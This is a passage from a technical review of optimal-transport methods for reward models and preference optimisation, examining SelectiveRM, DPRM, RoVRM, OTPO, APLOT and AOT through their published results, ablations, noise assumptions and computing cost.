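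The frozen embeddings may also have made the test easier. *RLHF Workflow*, which the SelectiveRM paper cites for the FsfairX model, lists all three test datasets as training data. If that list applies to this version of the model, responses with the same clean label may already have had similar embeddings, as SelectiveRM requires. This can't explain the whole gain, because SelectiveRM also reduced the error on PKU-SafeRLHF by 24 to 30 percent with embeddings from six Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 models.

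### Noise that depends on the response

The SelectiveRM paper presents its method as a remedy for instance-dependent noise, but describes the noise it injected with one flip rate for each class. In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SelectiveRM, tested the method on noise that varied between responses. They trained a separate model on the clean labels and used its predictions to set the probability that each response's label was flipped.

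SelectiveRM's squared errors were 0.065 on HelpSteer, 0.107 on UltraFeedback and 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, almost the same as before. These were the lowest among the twelve denoising methods that used no clean labels. However, the flip rates depended smoothly on a model's predictions, and human errors may be less regular.

### Safety after reinforcement learning

The SelectiveRM researchers also used their reward models to train two language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards within the group. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, so a shift like the one in the previous experiment would make no difference. The result therefore depends more on how well the reward model ranks responses.

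After 20 training steps, the researchers attacked the language models with prompts from three collections and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each response was safe. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| Language model | Attack collection | Ordinary reward model | ILDE | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 72.7 | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FFT | 21.7 | 25.5 | 26.8 |
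| Qwen2.5-7B | DAN | 65.8 | 67.1 | 68.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | HarmBench | 95.3 | 95.8 | 96.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | FFT | 78.4 | 80.8 | 82.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | DAN | 78.2 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

SelectiveRM comes first in every row, but most of the gains are small. The HarmBench test had 2,000 prompts, so the Qwen scores on it have a standard error of about one point. On that test, SelectiveRM leads ordinary training by 1.8 points and ILDE by 0.5. The largest gain over ordinary training is 5.1 points on FFT, where almost three-quarters of the trained model's responses were still unsafe. The judge counted every refusal as safe, and the researchers didn't test whether the models also refused harmless requests.

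The gains were larger in Pan and colleagues' later experiment, which used Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a newer judge. SelectiveRM raised the share of safe responses by 6 to 15 percentage points over ordinary training. On HarmBench, for example, the Llama model's score rose from 52.2 to 64.8 percent. This is better evidence that the method improves how a reward model ranks responses, though it isn't an independent replication.

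### Choosing the quota

SelectiveRM works best when the quota k is close to the share of correct labels. If 200 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled, a quota of 0.9 leaves out only 100 examples, so at least 100 wrong labels remain even if every example left out is mislabelled. A quota of 0.6 leaves out 400, at least 200 of which have correct labels. In the researchers' tests, results were best when k was near one minus the injected noise rate, but people with real data don't know that rate.

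The researchers set k to one minus Cleanlab's estimate. For SHP, that would leave out almost half the data based on a doubtful figure. Cleanlab also identifies the individual examples it considers mislabelled, so developers could simply delete them, but the researchers don't compare SelectiveRM with this option.

According to Pan and colleagues, noisy labels alone generally don't contain enough information to determine noise rates that vary between responses. Their method, CleanRM, therefore uses a small set of trusted labels. It estimates two rates for each response: μ, the chance that a good response gets label 0, and ν, the chance that a bad one gets label 1. It then replaces the observed label r with

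( r − ν ) / ( 1 − μ − ν )

If μ is 0.3 and ν is 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 1.5 and a label of 0 becomes −0.17. A good response gets the first value 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent of the time, so its corrected label averages 1, the true value. CleanRM learns the rates by using full transport to bring the corrected labels close to the trusted ones for similar responses. It then trains on every example with a loss that makes the same correction.

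With 5 percent of the training data as trusted labels, CleanRM lowered the squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF to 0.049, compared with 0.057 for SelectiveRM. Part of the difference may come from the trusted labels, which SelectiveRM did not have.

A quota can also let a model ignore a rare class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are good, all the labels are correct, and k is 0.8. A model that predicts that every response is bad has high losses only on the 100 good ones. The plan may leave out 200 examples, including all 100 of these, so the training loss can be close to zero, the same as for a perfect model. The errors published for HelpSteer imply a similar imbalance, with the smaller class making up about a tenth of the test responses. SelectiveRM didn't fail in this way there, but the injected flips had raised that class's share of the training labels to about a quarter, more than the plan could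 leave out.

### When the majority is wrong or only part of the story

SelectiveRM relies on correct labels agreeing with the labels of similar responses more often than wrong labels do. The SelectiveRM paper acknowledges that this may fail in adversarial settings, where errors resemble a systematic pattern, but an ordinary bias can also make it fail. Suppose a language-model judge labels 90 of 100 long, false answers as good. The reward model learns that such answers are good, so the 10 correct labels have the highest costs. Removing them raises the share of wrong labels in this group from 90 to 100 percent.

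Benchmark results for systematic errors can be misleading. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a systematic shift in the labels hardly affected RewardBench accuracy, which stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 percent. Shifting all ratings in the same direction probably preserves the order of most responses. But a preference for long answers changes the order, and no filter based on agreement can detect this bias if most of the labels share it.

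Correct labels can also look wrong when the embeddings miss an important detail. If most solutions to a sum are right, the plan may leave out a nearly identical solution that an annotator correctly rejected because its final number was wrong. Pan and colleagues make a related criticism, that selection methods in general can discard examples that are hard but correct.

Some pairs of responses may have no single correct label. Pan and colleagues give an example of two reasonable responses, one offering practical help and the other empathy, and note that neither quality is always more important. Their framework still assumes one true preference, here for practical help, and treats a label favouring the empathetic response as noise.

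SelectiveRM makes the same assumption. If 80 percent of annotators approve of a certain kind of response and 20 percent don't, ordinary training learns a probability of 0.8. With a quota of 0.8, SelectiveRM can leave out all the minority's labels and learn a probability close to 1. The reward model then doesn't reflect the disagreement, even though none of the annotators made a mistake.

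## Annotators' opinions and the choice of training data

SelectiveRM filters out labels that look noisy, which can also remove a minority's honest opinions. A reward model can keep those opinions if it predicts how a whole group of annotators would rate a response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a model, DPRM, in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* and trained it with a transport loss. RoVRM, another method from 2024, uses transport to choose the examples before training starts.

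### Ratings as a distribution

DPRM sorts responses into six categories, each with a fixed reward.

| Category | Reward |
|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| Neutral, harmless | 0.5 |
| Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
| Helpful, harmful | −1 |
| Neutral, harmful | −1.5 |
| Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

Each annotator picks one category for a response, and the training target is the share of annotators in each. When someone new rates a response that n people have already rated, each share becomes

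( n · old share + vote ) / ( n + 1 )

where the vote is 1 for the category that person picked and 0 for the others. If three of four annotators pick the first category and one picks the second, the shares are 75 and 25 percent. A fifth vote for the third category changes them to 60, 20 and 20. The researchers call this a Bayesian update, but it is a running average. They also mean it for people who change their minds, although the formula adds the new vote without removing the old one.

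If all the votes agree, DPRM moves 0.1 percent of the target to the next most likely category. Ordinary label smoothing spreads a little of the target over every category, which would mark some harmless responses as harmful.

The researchers had no ratings from a real crowd, so they asked a commercial language model to estimate how a wide range of people would rate each response in 12,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. For rejected responses, they added to the prompt that people had found them worse than the chosen ones, so the original human choice still influenced the estimate. The language model then voted as various characters, such as a strict scientist and an impulsive teenager, and the researchers used these votes to update the first estimate.

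### Ordinal costs

DPRM predicts a probability for each category. The cost of moving mass from category i to category j is the difference between their rewards, | rᵢ − rⱼ |, and the loss is the lowest total cost of turning the prediction into the target.

A scale with three levels, one point apart, shows what this cost adds. Suppose all the annotators choose level 3.

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Transport cost |
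|---|---|---|
| 99% on level 2, 1% on level 3 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99% on level 1, 1% on level 3 | 4.61 | 1.98 |

Cross-entropy depends only on the predicted probability of level 3, so it penalises both mistakes equally. If that probability is zero, the transport costs are exactly 1 and 2, and cross-entropy is infinite in both cases.

The cost matrix encodes the order of the levels. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which compares language models' survey answers with people's, notes that a cost of 1 between any two different categories turns transport into total variation, which ignores order. When the cost is a difference between numbers on a line, the distance can be computed from running totals without a solver, as in PLOT. *AcuityBench* (2026) uses running totals for medical urgency ratings.

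Someone still has to choose the numbers that represent the answers. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that ordinal codes don't imply equal distances, and that some codes impose an order on answers that differ in kind. DPRM's rewards have the second problem. "Not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of −1, so moving mass between them adds nothing to the loss. If everyone finds a response helpful but harmful, and the model predicts that everyone will find it unhelpful but harmless, the loss is zero.

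The tie may be a slip. The paper scores "harmful" at −3 on its own, which would put "helpful, harmful" at −2 if the scores were added, but the printed rewards fit a penalty of 2 rather than 3. A cost matrix doesn't have to put everything on a single scale, though. Adding the change in helpfulness to the change in harm would give this mistake a cost of 4.

### From six probabilities to one reward

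For reinforcement learning, DPRM averages the six rewards, weighted by their predicted probabilities pᵢ. The transport loss suits this step well. If q is the target and T is the best plan between p and q, then

| Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼ rⱼ | = | Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ ( rᵢ − rⱼ ) | ≤ Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ | rᵢ − rⱼ |

so a loss of 0.1 guarantees that the average reward is within 0.1 of the target's.

Averaging also discards the disagreement that the model has learned to predict. A response that everyone rates neutral and harmless gets a reward of 0.5, and so does one that 75 percent of people rate helpful and harmless and 25 percent rate helpful but harmful. The reward gives the language model in training no more information about these cases than a reward model trained directly on average ratings would. The DPRM researchers suggest that future work pass the whole distribution to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

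They also claim that the response favoured by more people always gets the higher reward, but this isn't true when the reward is an average. Suppose 60 percent of people rate response A helpful and harmless, the other 40 percent rate it unhelpful and harmful, and everyone rates response B neutral and harmless. A majority prefers A, but A's reward is −0.6 and B's is 0.5. Many developers would want this departure from majority rule because it gives weight to serious harm.

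### The number of opinions per response

A transport loss can erase disagreement between annotators when each response has only one rating. Suppose 70 percent of people would rate a certain kind of response at level 3 and 30 percent at level 1. With one rating per response, predicting level 3 gives an average transport cost of 0.3 · 2 = 0.6, and predicting level 1 gives 0.7 · 2 = 1.4. Any mixture of the two gives an average transport cost between these values, so the best prediction puts all the probability on level 3. Cross-entropy, by contrast, is lowest when the prediction matches the true split of 70 and 30.

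This happens because absolute differences favour the median over the mean. More ratings shrink the effect, but with five per response the best prediction still puts 80 percent of the probability on level 3. DPRM's simulated targets are less affected because each one already describes a group. A company that collects one rating per response would need to pool ratings of similar responses first, or use cross-entropy.

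### Results with simulated opinions

The researchers used DPRM, built on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to train three larger language models with PPO. Judges picked the best of five responses to each prompt, so equally good methods would each win about 20 percent of the time. The table gives win rates in percent for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on prompts from a dataset not used in training.

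| Reward model | Seven simulated judges, average | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 13.6 |
| Bradley-Terry | 20.7 | 17.0 |
| DPRM, cross-entropy | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| DPRM, "Wasserstein" loss | 19.0 | 21.9 |
| DPRM, transport loss | 29.1 | 29.7 |

On prompts similar to the training data, the transport version won in 20 of 21 combinations of language model and simulated judge. The simulated judges played the same characters that helped label the training data, so the human result is better evidence. The paper doesn't report how many people or prompts the human result is based on.

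DPRM with cross-entropy did about as well as Bradley-Terry training according to the human judges and worse according to the simulated ones, so predicting a distribution doesn't seem to help by itself. The gap between the last two rows is harder to explain, because the Wasserstein distance and DPRM's own loss are both transport costs based on a distance. The researchers don't say which cost the "Wasserstein" version used. If it used the categories' positions in the list, the choice of cost matters as much as using transport.

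The cross-entropy baseline may also have trained badly. The researchers had a trained DPRM rate the responses of each Llama model. Weighting those ratings by the published rewards gives an average of 0.58 before reinforcement learning, 0.59 after training with Bradley-Terry rewards, 0.62 with the transport version and 0.55 with the cross-entropy version. Reinforcement learning should not normally lower a model's reward, although the DPRM that gave the ratings may have disagreed with the cross-entropy one.

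### Predicting real disagreement

None of these experiments compares DPRM's predicted distributions with the opinions of real annotators. Zhang and Çöltekin made that kind of comparison with small text classifiers in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026). They used three datasets in which several people had rated how offensive, hateful or toxic each text was. They trained the classifiers to predict the full distribution of ratings and checked how well the predicted variance matched the variance among annotators' ratings. The Kullback-Leibler loss they used has the same gradient as cross-entropy on the same targets.

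| Dataset | Levels | Squared error, transport | Squared error, KL | Rank correlation, transport | Rank correlation, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.393 | 0.372 |
| Hate speech | 3 | 0.216 | 0.206 | 0.454 | 0.445 |
| Toxicity | 5 | 1.179 | 1.061 | 0.307 | 0.298 |

Transport was slightly better at ranking texts by how much people disagreed about them, but its error was lower on only one of the three datasets. An order-aware loss without transport, which predicts whether the rating is above each threshold, had a lower error than transport on hate speech and toxicity. A large general advantage for transport therefore seems unlikely, though reward models may behave differently.

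Other researchers have pursued DPRM's goal in different ways. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that predicts a distribution over ordered ratings and uses the distribution's variance to measure uncertainty. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tests whether distributional reward models can identify the pairs on which annotators disagree, which would be a useful test for DPRM too. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance only to measure whose opinions existing reward models match.

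### Text preferences for a visual reward model

A visual reward model scores answers to questions about images. One of its main uses is to discourage hallucination, in which a model describes things that aren't in the picture. Preference data with images are scarce, so Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *RoVRM*, added text-only data. They had about 83,000 visual pairs, and more than 340,000 text pairs from UltraFeedback. Training has three phases:

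1. The reward model learns general preferences from text pairs.
2. It trains on visual pairs in which a written caption replaces each image.
3. It trains on visual pairs with the images themselves.

The researchers choose the data in reverse order. They first pick the 10,000 caption pairs closest to the visual data, then the 20,000 text pairs closest to those caption pairs. Using 40,000 text pairs gave worse results.

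### Gradients as descriptions of examples

RoVRM compares examples by how each one would change the reward model. It briefly trains a reward model with LoRA on 5,000 pairs, then computes the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss for every candidate pair. Multiplying each gradient by a random matrix shortens it to 8,192 numbers and roughly preserves the distances between gradients.

If g is the gradient of the loss on a text pair and h the gradient of the loss on a visual pair, a small training step of size η on the text pair changes the loss on the visual pair by about −η · (g · h). Training on one pair therefore lowers the loss on the other when their gradients point in similar directions. Distances between gradients also depend on their lengths, which tend to be smaller for pairs that the model already ranks confidently.

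Each text pair's score is its average transport distance to 5,000 pairs from the next phase, with Euclidean distance as the cost function. The pairs with the lowest scores go into the training set.

As published, this formula doesn't need optimal transport. Each gradient is a single point, and there is only one way to move all the mass from one point to another, so the transport cost is the Euclidean distance. The paper also defines the score as "the sum of the solved γ", where γ is the transport plan. In balanced transport that sum is the total mass, which is the same for every pair.

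The code must do something else, because transport and Euclidean distance gave different results in the experiments. It may treat each gradient as an unordered collection of 8,192 numbers. After a random projection, those numbers look like draws from a bell curve whose width is proportional to the gradient's length. Transport between two such collections would mainly compare the gradients' lengths and ignore their directions.

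Averaging distances also loses an advantage of transport between datasets. Suppose 60 percent of the visual gradients lie at −10 on a line and 40 percent at 10. A text pair at −10 has an average distance of 8 and a text pair at 10 has an average distance of 12, so selection takes pairs near the larger group first and may never reach the smaller one. A transport plan between the two datasets would have to match text pairs to both groups.

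### The effect of selection

The table compares reward models on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model for images and text. The reward model either picked the best of eight responses or guided reinforcement learning (RL). Lower is better for the hallucination rate on the AMBER benchmark, and higher is better for LLaVA-Bench, a test of helpfulness.

| Training data | Hallucination, best of 8 (%) | LLaVA-Bench, best of 8 | Hallucination, RL (%) | LLaVA-Bench, RL |
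|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual pairs only | 29.0 | 73.6 | 29.1 | 72.8 |
| Three phases, all data | 25.1 | 80.6 | 32.2 | 75.2 |
| Random selection | 26.9 | 77.2 | 24.3 | 74.2 |
| Euclidean distance | 27.9 | 76.6 | 26.0 | 74.3 |
| Cosine similarity | 25.7 | 78.9 | 25.2 | 75.1 |
| Transport | 23.9 | 82.0 | 23.4 | 78.3 |

With best-of-8 sampling, randomly chosen text data accounts for 3.6 points of the 8.4-point gain on LLaVA-Bench, and selecting the data by optimal transport adds the other 4.8. But using all the data comes within 1.4 points of using the selected data, while removing the text phase lowers the score by 10.7 points. Selection matters more in reinforcement learning, where training on all the data raised the hallucination rate to 32.2 percent.

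Euclidean distance did no better than random selection on three of the four measures, and cosine similarity did only slightly better. Transport should equal the Euclidean distance here, so it is surprising that it did so much better. Until someone explains what the code computes, the gain is evidence for this selection procedure but little evidence about transport in general.

Selection by optimal transport also beat random selection on both benchmarks in all eight combinations of four language models and two ways of using the reward model. But the same few reward models probably served for all eight, in which case one unlucky random sample would have lowered the baseline every time, making the consistency weaker evidence than it looks. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions. The human evaluation compared RoVRM with training on visual pairs alone, so it doesn't test the selection method.

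The evidence that text data helps is stronger. When the first phase used text data, training on 5,000 visual pairs gave results comparable to training on all 83,000 without text data. The order of the phases also matters, because mixing all three kinds of data in one phase raised the hallucination rate in reinforcement learning to 38.5 percent.

### Later work on text preferences

Several of the same researchers later kept the training phases but dropped the selection by transport. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning on text, then captions, then images and video to train a reward model that writes out its reasoning. They draw 400,000 text examples and 20,000 caption examples at random. With all the stages, an eight-billion-parameter model reached 75.9 percent accuracy on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6 percent when trained on multimodal data alone. Leaving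 out the text stage and the fine-tuning that precedes it lowered accuracy to 68.8 percent, and leaving out the caption data lowered it to 74.3 percent. The researchers don't compare random sampling with selection by transport, so selection might still help, but text data can produce large gains without it.

*BaseReward* (2025) also reports that text preferences help multimodal reward models. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) avoids choosing training examples by merging the parameters of a text reward model and a vision-language model. The merged models judged responses better than either the text reward models or the vision-language models' own scoring.

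## What the transport step adds to simpler methods

An ablation measures what one part of a method contributes by removing it and keeping the rest. OTPO has the most complete ablations, and most of its benefit comes from a length correction that doesn't need transport.

### OTPO with and without transport

OTPO changes DPO by giving both responses the same total weight and using a transport plan to divide that total among the tokens. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* tests these two changes separately and together, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results.

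| How weight is divided | Total weight of each response | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (DPO) | Its own length | 48.14 | 51.52 |
| By transport | Its own length | 48.51 | 52.12 |
| Equally | Length of the shorter response | 52.60 | 46.36 |
| By cosine similarity | Length of the shorter response | 53.28 | 46.09 |
| By transport (OTPO) | Length of the shorter response | 53.37 | 47.58 |
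| By transport | Average of the two lengths | 52.79 | 46.69 |
| By transport | Length of the longer response | 49.85 | 44.77 |

Equalising the total weights of the two responses, without transport, raises the length-controlled win rate by 4.46 points, which is 85 percent of OTPO's gain over DPO. This only requires multiplying the weights in the longer response by the ratio of the two lengths. Adding transport then raises the win rate by another 0.77 points, or about six of the 805 questions. Without equal totals, transport adds 0.37 points to DPO.

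The similarity version compares each token's vector with the average vector of the other response and gives closer tokens more weight. Transport beats this version by 0.09 points, which is less than one question. Its lead in raw win rate is 1.5 points, or 12 questions, which could also be due to chance.

The total weight given to a response matters more than how that weight is divided among its tokens. Setting both responses' totals to the length of the longer response lowers OTPO's win rate by 3.5 points. Multiplying every weight in a pair by a constant has the same effect on the loss as multiplying β by that constant, so this comparison is partly a test of β. Without rescaling, the win rate is only 26.4 percent. The OTPO paper attributes this to swings in total weight that made the updates too aggressive. But the untrained model scored 22.9 percent, so the weights may instead have been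 too small for the model to learn much.

These runs used an entropy weight ε of 1, which may have hidden some of the benefit of transport. In a separate test on a smaller model, a larger ε made the token weights more equal. The runs on HelpSteer2 prompts used an ε of 0.1, but the paper has no ablation for them.

SamPO is a rough substitute because it also equalises the totals, but it keeps a random sample of tokens from the longer response. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

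| Model and source of prompts | DPO | SamPO | OTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 48.1 | 52.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 27.9 | 27.0 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | 26.0 | 24.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HelpSteer2 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 20.5 |
| Mistral-7B, HelpSteer2 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 30.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, HelpSteer2 | 16.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |

SamPO does worse than DPO in three of the six settings, so equal totals don't always help. OTPO leads SamPO in all six, by 1.2 to 3.0 points, which is the best evidence that its token weights are useful. However, some of that lead may come from keeping all the tokens, since SamPO discards some. Running the equal-weight and similarity versions in the other five settings would show whether OTPO's lead depends on transport.

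### PointMargin

Li and colleagues compare APLOT with PointMargin, a version that has no transport plan. PointMargin adds up the costs in a pair's row to get its margin:

μᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ

APLOT multiplies each cost by its weight in the transport plan, then adds the results. PointMargin appears only in the plot of validation accuracy during training on 40,000 Skywork pairs. It learned about as fast as APLOT at first but finished with lower accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to APLOT's "distributional perspective".

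The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transport, because the two margins have very different sizes. The N² weights in a plan for N pairs sum to 1, so their average is 1/N². PointMargin effectively gives every cost a weight of 1. The next table shows the margins when every cost is 0.3, and the push on a pair with a reward gap of 1.

| Pairs in the batch | APLOT margin | PointMargin margin | Push, APLOT | Push, PointMargin |
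|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.009 | 9.6 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 0.002 | 38.4 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

With 128 pairs, PointMargin's push stays close to 1 until the reward gap reaches the thirties. Easy and hard pairs therefore get almost the same push, so PointMargin loses even the emphasis on hard pairs that the ordinary loss has. APLOT's margin is almost zero. If the code follows the printed formulas, the plot compares a loss that ignores difficulty with one that is nearly the same as Bradley-Terry.

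APLOT's fast learning suggests that the code scales at least one of the margins differently. Li and colleagues report neither of two fair controls. One would divide PointMargin's sum by N², which is equivalent to using a uniform transport plan. The other would use the annotated pair's own cost divided by N, which gave the harder pair the larger margin in the two-pair example.

### SelectiveRM without its embeddings or its quota

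SelectiveRM extends full transport between labels and predictions by adding the distance between embeddings to the transport cost and setting a quota that leaves some labels unmatched. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* tests each addition separately. The table gives squared errors after the researchers flipped 20 percent of the training labels.

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
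|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Full transport, labels only | 0.079 | 0.118 | 0.078 |
| Full transport, labels and embeddings | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| Partial transport, labels only | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| Partial transport, labels and embeddings | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Partial transport on labels alone gives 84 to 90 percent of the full method's improvement. Adding the embeddings lowers the error by only another 0.002 on the first two datasets and 0.005 on the third. Leaving out suspect labels therefore seems to matter much more than comparing similar responses.

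However, the results for the two label-only versions are hard to explain. Without the embedding distance, the published cost doesn't link a label to its own response, so the model should learn very little about individual responses. Yet both versions beat ordinary training on all three datasets, so the code probably uses information that the published cost omits. It might match each label only with its own prediction, which would make partial transport the same as dropping the highest-loss examples. But full transport would then be the same as ordinary training, and the results in the first two rows differ.

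The third row suggests that SelectiveRM does more than apply a loss threshold, which was an open question earlier. If embedding distances were so large that every label stayed with its own response, full transport would be the same as ordinary training. But on HelpSteer, full transport lowers the error from 0.083 to 0.067. Unless different training settings caused the gap, the transport plan must be matching some labels with other responses.

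### Dropping high-loss examples or rescaling the scores

The most direct test of SelectiveRM would be to compare it with a method that only sorts examples by loss and drops the same fraction, starting with the highest losses. The SelectiveRM paper doesn't include this comparison, but two of its baselines, Co-Teaching and CNLCU, are related. CNLCU also accounts for uncertainty in the losses.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
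|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| CNLCU | 0.074 | 0.112 | 0.081 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM clearly beats both on HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. Part of the difference could come from how many examples each method drops, since SelectiveRM works best when its quota matches the noise rate. Comparing it with a plain threshold that uses the same quota would remove this doubt.

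An even simpler method is to take an ordinary model's predictions and undo the shift that flipped labels cause in them. Applying the earlier calculation to the researchers' tests with larger frozen models on PKU-SafeRLHF gives these squared errors.

| Frozen model | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, shift undone (calculated) | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
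| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.061 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.078 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.068 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.088 | 0.057 | 0.062 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.059 |

The published absolute errors are again within 0.003 of the predicted ones, and the corrected predictions would beat SelectiveRM every time. The correction still depends on a known, uniform flip rate, and it can't account for SelectiveRM's gains in safety after reinforcement learning.

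The 20 percent noise rate also favours methods that remove noise. Cleanlab's estimates of the noise rate in these three datasets before the researchers added more range from 1.4 to 6.1 percent. When the researchers flipped only 5 percent of the labels, SelectiveRM's errors were 0.056, 0.104 and 0.052. They report no results for ordinary training at that level, so it is unclear how much SelectiveRM helps when few labels are wrong.

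### AOT, DPO and other transport methods

Paired AOT without the sorting step is DPO, so the comparisons by Melnyk and colleagues measure what sorting contributes. Both methods use the same data and the same β. Paired AOT scores 7.6 points higher than DPO in the repeated runs on Merlinite-7B and 0.5 to 6.5 points higher on the other four models. This is the strongest result for any transport step, although the cause is somewhat uncertain without data on response lengths.

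Other groups have found smaller advantages in answer quality. After correcting for length, Yao, Yuan and Chen found that AOT performed about as well as DPO on a much smaller model. The OTPO paper makes a wider comparison of 16 methods, each used to train Llama-3-8B on HelpSteer2 prompts. The table shows DPO and the six methods with the highest length-controlled win rates, but omits LDDPO, which ties with AOT.

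| Method | Main feature | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OTPO | Token weights from transport | 29.64 |
| BCO | A classifier that separates chosen from rejected responses | 29.23 |
| RSO | Hinge loss | 28.93 |
| R-DPO | Correction for a given rate of wrong labels | 28.66 |
| CDPO | Label smoothing | 28.62 |
| AOT | Sorting | 28.55 |
| DPO | Pairwise logistic loss | 27.91 |

Four methods without transport score slightly higher than AOT. OTPO scores 0.41 points higher than BCO, a difference of about three questions. Each rate has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so the test can't distinguish between the top six methods.

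The test may also have disadvantaged AOT. The researchers used a batch of 128 pairs on four GPUs, so each GPU could sort at most 32 pairs together. If the GPUs processed their pairs in smaller groups to save memory, AOT would have behaved more like DPO. The researchers don't specify the group size or which version of AOT they used.

On the written attack prompts that Zhu, Bai and colleagues used, AOT beat DPO, and DPO with PLOT beat both. But PLOT kept most of its effect when all token costs were equal, so this result is only weak evidence that matching tokens helps.

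Neither the APLOT paper nor the SelectiveRM paper compares its method with another that uses transport. Both methods produce reward models, but APLOT trains on pairs and SelectiveRM on single labels. Comparing them would require a dataset with both kinds of label.

### Errors from small batches

Solving transport between full datasets at every update takes too much computation, so most of these methods solve it for one mini-batch at a time. Chance differences between the samples then produce transport costs that the full problem doesn't have.

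Suppose two datasets are identical, each with half its items at 0 and half at 1, and matching a 0 with a 1 has a cost of 1. The transport cost between the full datasets is zero. But a random batch from one dataset often contains more ones than a batch from the other, and balanced transport must match the surplus ones with zeros. The average cost is 0.375 for batches of two items, 0.10 for 32, 0.05 for 128 and 0.025 for 512. Using four times as many items roughly halves the error here, but the error shrinks much more slowly for embeddings with many dimensions.

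SelectiveRM's results improved as the batch grew from 64 examples and were best at about 512. The researchers conclude that transport needs enough examples to capture the structure of the data. A larger batch contains more similar responses to compare. But both sides of SelectiveRM's transport problem contain the same examples, so each label can always stay with its own response, and the surplus in the example above can't occur.

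SelectiveRM's fixed quota could also explain the batch-size result. With 20 percent of labels wrong, a batch of 64 has 12.8 wrong labels on average, but the number typically varies by about 3, so some batches have more wrong labels than the quota can leave out. Even a filter that always removed wrong labels first would miss about 10 percent of them in batches of 64, compared with 3.5 percent in batches of 512. Dropping high-loss examples with a fixed quota would have the same problem, so the batch-size result isn't specific to transport.

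Batch size also changes the number of updates and the randomness of each one. Results stopped improving beyond a batch size of 512, which suggests that such effects matter too, since a larger sample should only improve the transport estimate.

AOT needs large batches, but it can split them across GPUs with little communication. Melnyk and colleagues fitted 35 samples on each of eight GPUs. Because AOT reduces each response to a single score, the GPUs only had to exchange those scores to sort all 280 together. OTPO doesn't need large batches, because each of its transport problems covers the tokens of one preference pair, which are all available.

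### Computing cost

The transport step usually takes little compute compared with running a large language model. The amount depends on how many items it matches and which solver it uses.

| Method | Items on each side | Solver | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOT | Up to 35 scores per GPU | Sorting | About an hour per run in total |
| PLOT | The whole vocabulary | Sorting and running totals | Less than 3 percent more than DPO |
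| APLOT | Up to 128 responses | Entropic | No timing |
| OTPO | The tokens of one response | Entropic, unbalanced | Slightly more than DPO |
| SelectiveRM | 64 to 2,048 examples | Partial transport | No timing |

For two responses of 300 tokens each, OTPO's cost matrix has 90,000 entries, and with vectors of 4,096 numbers, filling it takes about a billion arithmetic operations. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on the same 600 tokens takes about 30 trillion. The Sinkhorn steps add little arithmetic, although many small steps can use a GPU inefficiently. Memory isn't a problem either, because the matrix takes only about 16 megabytes even for two responses of 2,000 tokens each.

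Tuning can take more compute than the solver. The OTPO researchers tried two values of ε, so choosing between them took a second training run. They argue that this compares well with SimPO, for which they list up to 12 combinations of settings. But SamPO has no extra settings to tune, and neither does the version with equal totals and no transport, which gets most of OTPO's gain in the one setting where they tested it.

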